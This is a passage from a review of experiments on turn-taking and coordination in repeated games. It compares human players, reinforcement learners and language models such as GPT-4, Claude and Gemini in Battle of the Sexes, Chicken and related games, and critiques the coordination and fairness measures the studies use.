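Their main measure looks at every run of *n* consecutive rounds, where *n* is the number of players. Let *f* be the number of different players who reach the prize during the run, τ the total number of arrivals, and *Y* the number of arrivals in a given round. The run scores

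(*f*/τ)² × [the sum of (*n* − *Y*) over the run] / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

The first part of the score falls when the same players keep arriving, and the second part falls when players tie. With two players, a run in which each wins once scores 1, a run in which one player wins twice scores 0.25, and a run with two ties scores 0. The final score is the average over all runs.

The next table applies the measure to 100 rounds without ties. Reward fairness is the smallest total reward divided by the largest, counting only players who received any reward.

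| Pattern | Reward fairness | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 |
| Two wins each in turn | 1 | 0.62 |
| One player wins the first 50 rounds, the other the last 50 | 1 | 0.26 |
| One player wins every round | 1 | 0.25 |

This version of reward fairness is lenient, as the last row shows, because it excludes a player who never wins. Including that player would reduce the score to 0.

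Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of Q-learners and compared them with agents that moved at random. These are the alternation scores of learners that remembered who won the previous round:

| Players | Q-learners | Random players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The learners alternated less than random players at every group size, although their reward fairness was often above 0.9 (0.96 with five players, for example). Their alternation scores rose early in training and then dropped as they explored less, so the strategies they settled on concentrated the wins more than chance would. A neural-network version of Q-learning did no better in a test with three players.

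The result doesn't carry over directly to the Battle of the Exes, because a player who waits there still gets the lesser prize, while a player who waits in the Honey-Jar Game gets nothing. With two players, waiting on the other's turn and colliding both earn 0, so the reward gives no immediate reason to wait. With three, tying with the player whose turn it is earns 33 or 11, depending on the version, while waiting earns 0. Agents have to learn that losing now leads to winning later, which Papadopoulos and colleagues consider one of the main reasons they fail. No people played the game, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

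### Learners with human-like preferences

Some researchers have tried to make agents more realistic by changing what they are rewarded for. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's learners, which were penalized for falling behind their partner, took turns more readily in the Battle of the Exes. In 2020, Raphael Köster and his co-authors gave groups of reinforcement learners different preferences and found that they could still form conventions, with some agents working against their own preferred outcome.

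Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated games between "AI" and "human" agents, with no human participants. The "human" agents are programs based on prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses count for more than equal gains. In this study they count 2.25 times as much. One kind of "human" agent uses Q-learning. The other is given the payoffs and never learns, but acts as if its partner will make the best response to whatever it does.

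In Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, two agents of the second kind insist on their own favourites forever and get nothing, because each expects the other to give way. In Chicken, they crash every round. When one of these agents plays a learner in Battle of the Sexes, the learner gives in. The loss-averse learners never secured their own favourite outright against a different kind of agent. Without memory, they sometimes gave way in about 90% of rounds, insisted in the rest, and earned almost nothing.

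When agents remembered two rounds, some pairs chose each event half the time. We cannot tell from this frequency alone whether they were taking turns or choosing at random. Waldner and colleagues say that their model is not meant to predict how people and AI systems behave. Its fully informed "humans" are unlike the students in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment, most of whom took turns.

### What a fair comparison needs

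A score means little unless we know what random play would achieve. In the Honey-Jar Game, two random players have a fairness score of 0.97. Arifovic and Ledyard's test for alternation is much harder to pass by luck, because it requires the right pattern over the last four rounds. Two players tossing coins would produce that pattern only once in 64 matches, so the 40% of human pairs who passed were clearly not playing at random. However, the test wrongly counts pairs who take turns in long blocks as having settled on one outcome.

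People and algorithms should also have the same number of rounds to learn. Arifovic and Ledyard's pairs played 40 rounds, while Papadopoulos and colleagues trained two agents for 1,000 rounds and ten agents for about 385,000. Some earlier models of Battle of the Sexes produced frequent turn-taking, but only after thousands of rounds of training before the simulated experiment. People cannot start from nothing because they have a lifetime of experience with taking turns, but researchers can at least report how much training the algorithm had.

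Knowing a partner's payoffs affects alternation as much as practice does. When people could no longer see those payoffs, the share who alternated fell from 40% to 29% with equal payoffs and from 40% to 5% with unequal ones. If an algorithm that sees only its own rewards were compared with people who see both players' payoffs, some of the effect of this missing information would be mistaken for a difference in learning ability.

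A model should fit individual players as well as averages. Suppose 40% of human pairs always alternate and the rest never do. A model in which every pair alternates 40% of the time would match the average but not the behavior of any pair. A stricter test would be to fit the model to some players' choices and then use it to predict other players' choices round by round.

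## Language models compared with people

The algorithms in the last section had to discover turn-taking by trial and error, whereas large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have already learned from vast amounts of human writing, including plenty about fairness and game theory. To have a model play, experimenters describe the game in words, list what both players have done so far, and ask for the next choice. The model stays the same from round to round, so it can adapt only by using this history.

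Most of these experiments compare models with an equilibrium or with chance. Only one experiment below included people, and they played against a model, not against each other.

### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. The strongest was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the paper's version of Battle of the Sexes, a player got 10 points if both players chose that player's favourite option, 7 if both chose the partner's favourite, and 0 if they chose differently. The options had neutral names, F and J, and each game lasted ten rounds.

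One of GPT-4's partners was a program that alternated between the two actions, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched the program in only five rounds, which earned it 50 points and the program 35. If it had matched the program in every round, both would have earned 85.

A coin toss would also have matched the program half the time. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, players coordinate 48% of the time and average about 41 points each over ten rounds. GPT-4 did better than that without responding to its partner, so beating the equilibrium is weak evidence that a player can coordinate.

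Holding out can make sense against a person, who might give up their turns. But the program GPT-4 played against never gave up its turns. GPT-4 lost 7 points each time it refused, and would have gained only 3 from each extra turn it won.

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording explained why GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option. They changed the labels, the order of the options and the units of payoff, and they presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 still kept choosing its preferred option. When they changed the payoffs so that it preferred the other option, it kept choosing that one instead.

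The five models also played 144 two-by-two games. Each model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had served its interests in every round. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes. The second score is better than it looks, because this measure counts sharing as a loss. With payoffs of 10 and 7, two players who took turns perfectly would score only 0.85 each.

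### Asking for a prediction first

GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards while playing the game, and from round 3 onwards when reading the record of the same game as an outside observer.

GPT-4 made the same choices that fictitious play would have made, because its partner program never insisted on its own preferred option more than half the time, and with these payoffs giving way becomes worthwhile only above 59%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was counting its partner's choices, as fictitious play does.

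The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before making each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. If it insisted on its preferred option for the first four rounds and followed the program after that, it would match in eight rounds and earn 71 points instead of 50.

### People paired with GPT-4

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told participants that their partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played against GPT-4. One group played against the ordinary version and the other against the version that predicted first.

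In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and earned more with the predicting version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it led to slightly more mutual cooperation but no detectable difference in people's earnings. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

The experiment compares two versions of GPT-4 as partners, so it can't show how well two people would have done under the same conditions. The predicting version may have increased earnings and the frequency of coordination by joining in when people took turns or by giving way more often, and these two results alone don't show which.

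### Newer models over ten rounds

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2025, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (*FAIRGAME*, 2025) ran ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and a GPT-4 model. They tested five languages and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

All four models coordinated more often as the rounds went on. By the end, pairs of Claude agents coordinated almost perfectly and pairs of GPT-4 agents did so moderately well, while Mistral and especially Llama pairs still often failed to. Payoffs fell sharply when agents were instructed to have a selfish personality. Even a selfish player does better by yielding to a partner who insists, so the instruction seems to have made agents stubborn.

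Buscemi and colleagues tracked how often the two agents made the same choice over the ten rounds. A pair that always went to the fight would produce the same curve as a pair that took turns, so this measure does not show whether Claude's near-perfect coordination was turn-taking.

A much larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), has a similar gap. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Six of the games were coordination tasks, including two versions of Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. Across these six tasks, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Players choosing at random would match about half the time in the games with two options.

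The differences between models were much larger in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that models from different developers have converged on coordination but not on cooperation. But the pooled rate may hide differences in Battle of the Sexes. If each of the six games counts equally, a model that coordinated perfectly in both versions would score only 17 percentage points higher than one that coordinated half the time and had the same results in the other four games. The pool also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so a perfect score would not be desirable.

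The nine most advanced models played only against fixed programs, and only once in each condition. Affonso designed three programs for Battle of the Sexes: one always chose the first option, one always chose the second, and one alternated. An agent that always chose its preferred option, as GPT-4 did, would match these programs in half the rounds on average. An agent that copied its partner's last choice would match them in about 65% of rounds, even though it would fail against the alternating program in every round after the first. A fairly high coordination rate therefore doesn't show that a model can take turns.

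### One round against a copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed the history altogether. Two copies of a model each made a single choice without communicating, and each knew that its partner was running the same model. Each copy read the payoff table, with the instruction to maximise its own reward, and gave a probability for every action. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate the pair's expected joint payoff, *A*, and converted it into a score:

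score = (*A* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *A* is at least *N*,

score = (*A* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *A* is less than *N*.

*N* is the joint payoff in the symmetric equilibrium, or in the worst one if there are several. *O* and *W* are the highest and lowest joint payoffs in the table. For the couple with payoffs of 3 and 2, *N* is 2.4, *O* is 5 and *W* is 0.

| What the pair does | Coordination | Joint payoff | Score |
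|---|---|---|---|
| Always meets | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| Meets three times in four | 75% | 3.75 | 0.52 |
| Tosses separate coins | 50% | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Plays the mixed equilibrium | 48% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Each insists 80% of the time | 32% | 1.6 | −0.33 |
| Both always insist | 0% | 0 | −1 |

The score ignores fairness, since a couple who always went to the fight would get 1.

The study covered 13 models and seven kinds of game, with two to ten actions per player. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google, scored 1.00 in five of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI, scored at least 0.86 in four, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared good. In the couple's game, scores in that range would mean that the couple met on 72% to 79% of evenings.

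The other 11 models were small models that anyone can download, and their results varied widely. Several scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games but did well in games that required matching. One of them, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes, equivalent to the couple meeting on 6% of evenings. Larger models in this group did not consistently outscore smaller ones.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the pattern to copies reasoning alike. If one copy settles on the first action in the list, it can expect the other to do the same. This is ideal when they need to match, but when they need to differ, they end up in the same place. For example, if two coffee shops are equally good and each copy goes to the first one 90% of the time, they avoid each other on only 18% of days, for a score of −0.64.

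In Battle of the Sexes, identical reasoning can help or prevent two copies of a language model from coordinating, depending on how they describe their options. They meet if both choose "the first event on the list", but go to different events if both choose "my favourite".

### Could the player numbers break the tie?

Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player number to tell them apart, but they also describe querying the two copies as Players 1 and 2. If each copy knew its number, both could follow a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action and player 2 takes the second".

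The scores suggest that some models did have some difference between their copies to work with. With two actions available, two copies that receive the same text and answer independently can choose different actions at most half the time on average. If every successful outcome has the same payoff, this is also the equilibrium rate, so their expected score can't be above 0. With more actions, copies are more likely to differ by luck, but the equilibrium rate rises by the same amount.

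GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. In a game with two actions and equal payoffs, a score of 0.86 means choosing different actions about 93% of the time. Its copies must have seen something that distinguished their roles, such as a player number or the layout of the payoff table. If the small models saw it too, they failed to turn it into a rule for choosing actions. The experiment would then measure how well models use an arbitrary difference between players, which is a useful skill, but not how they play when nothing distinguishes them. Sending both copies exactly the same text would show whether they relied on such a difference.

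The Chicken scores need separate interpretation because a pair may be able to score well without taking different roles. With Aumann's payoffs, the joint payoff is highest when both players swerve, so two copies that both swerved would score 1. This may be why Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76 in Chicken but below −0.5 in anti-coordination.

The small models also struggled in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues had them play games between two teams of two or three agents each. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 because of cost.

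### The same game told as a story

Coordination problems rarely appear as payoff tables. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the games as realistic, high-stakes dilemmas, such as two hospitals that each have to choose a technical standard. The same model advised each side separately, and the researchers combined the two answers. They tested 15 models on 141 Battle of the Sexes stories and 180 pure coordination stories.

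On average, the two answers matched in 47% of the Battle of the Sexes stories and 80% of the pure coordination stories. Coin tosses would match half the time in both. The researchers counted refusals and unreadable answers as failures, which slightly lowers the models' match rates.

They also gave 14 of the models only the payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. The table shows how often the answers matched in each version.

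| Model | Battle of the Sexes: story | Battle of the Sexes: bare payoffs | Pure coordination: story | Pure coordination: bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 11% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 28% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 14% | 84% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 23% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 36% | 85% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 94% | 73% | 100% |

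Removing the story made coordination almost perfect in the pure coordination game but much less successful for most models in Battle of the Sexes. When the options differ only in their labels, a model can choose A on the assumption that its partner will too. But most models seem to ignore the labels and choose their own favourite once each player prefers a different option. If both players choose their favourite with the same probability, a matching rate of 11% means that this probability is about 94% or 6%.

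Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 68% of the stories, more than two players could achieve if each insisted independently with the same probability. Something in the stories must have helped, perhaps by making one option or one side's claim look more reasonable. In the human experiments with labels, by contrast, a tiny difference in payoffs pushed coordination below chance.

Llama 3.2 3B has the highest score in the second column, but it appears to have chosen the same label whatever the payoffs were. That works perfectly when the aim is to match, so the score probably has nothing to do with strategy. The same model scored zero with bare payoffs in a game where one action is best for both players.

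Cobben and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a focal point when choosing between two equally good standards, Alpha and Beta, for a hospital. It reasoned that Alpha comes first in the alphabet and in the text, that the other hospital would notice this too, and that both should therefore choose Alpha. In a version of the pure coordination stories with explicit payoffs, shuffling the order of the options lowered the average matching rate by 10.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell from 69% to 52%, about the same as chance, so it had relied almost entirely on the order.

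### Partners that reason differently

If copies of the same model fail to coordinate because they insist in the same way, pairing different models should help. Cobben and colleagues tested this by combining one model's advice to the first side with another's advice to the second. The average matching rate rose by 6 percentage points in Battle of the Sexes but fell by 8 in pure coordination. In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Claude 4.5 Opus, which already coordinated well with itself, lost 9.

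These pairings needed no new games, because a model's advice didn't depend on who was advising the other side. In repeated play, two different models would also each have to learn how the other plays, which this method can't capture.

Affonso also cites a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which larger groups of language models developed naming conventions. Agents in this setting benefit equally from matching on any name, so the task is closer to the baboons' colour ranking than to Battle of the Sexes.

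### Yielding in Chicken

Most models yield readily in Chicken. In Affonso's study, 20 of the 25 models chose the risky option less than 9% of the time. In the stories used by Cobben and colleagues, the two answers combined to give the best joint outcome, usually mutual yielding, in 77% of cases. Mutual yielding is good for the pair, but a partner who insists can take advantage of a player who yields readily.

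Cobben and colleagues added to the Chicken stories a private message from the other party, announcing that it would take the safe action. Across six language models, the share of stories that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26%. Each side acted on the other's announcement and went straight, a problem that the theory of cheap talk predicts.

Crashes rose further, to 38%, when the text said that a binding contract committed the other party to swerve. This figure is partly a product of the method, because each side learned only about the other's contract and remained free to go straight. If both had really signed such contracts, neither could have gone straight without breaking its own.

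### How close the human comparisons come

None of these studies had people and models play the same game under the same conditions. The next table lists the models' results next to the closest human results from earlier sections.

| Test | Models | Coin tosses | Nearest human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 with an alternating partner | 50% of rounds | 50% | 93% of rounds after a first success |
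| Battle of the Sexes, one round | 47% of stories | 50% | 41% without messages |
| Pure coordination, one round | 80% of stories | 50% | 64% to 82% with an obvious label |

In a single round, both people and models coordinate well when their interests agree, but no better than chance when those interests conflict. The similarity may be superficial, because the models gave advice about a story and were paired with copies of themselves. Models also vary widely around their average, from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

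The difference in repeated play is much larger. GPT-4 only had to follow a pattern its partner had already started, which should have been easier than the task given to the students in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment, who had to establish a pattern with a partner who was also trying to win the first turn. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model and had to answer without reasoning first, and the studies of newer models report whether players matched, but not who got the better outcome. To compare newer models with people, researchers would need to record the order of outcomes in each game, as they already do for human pairs.
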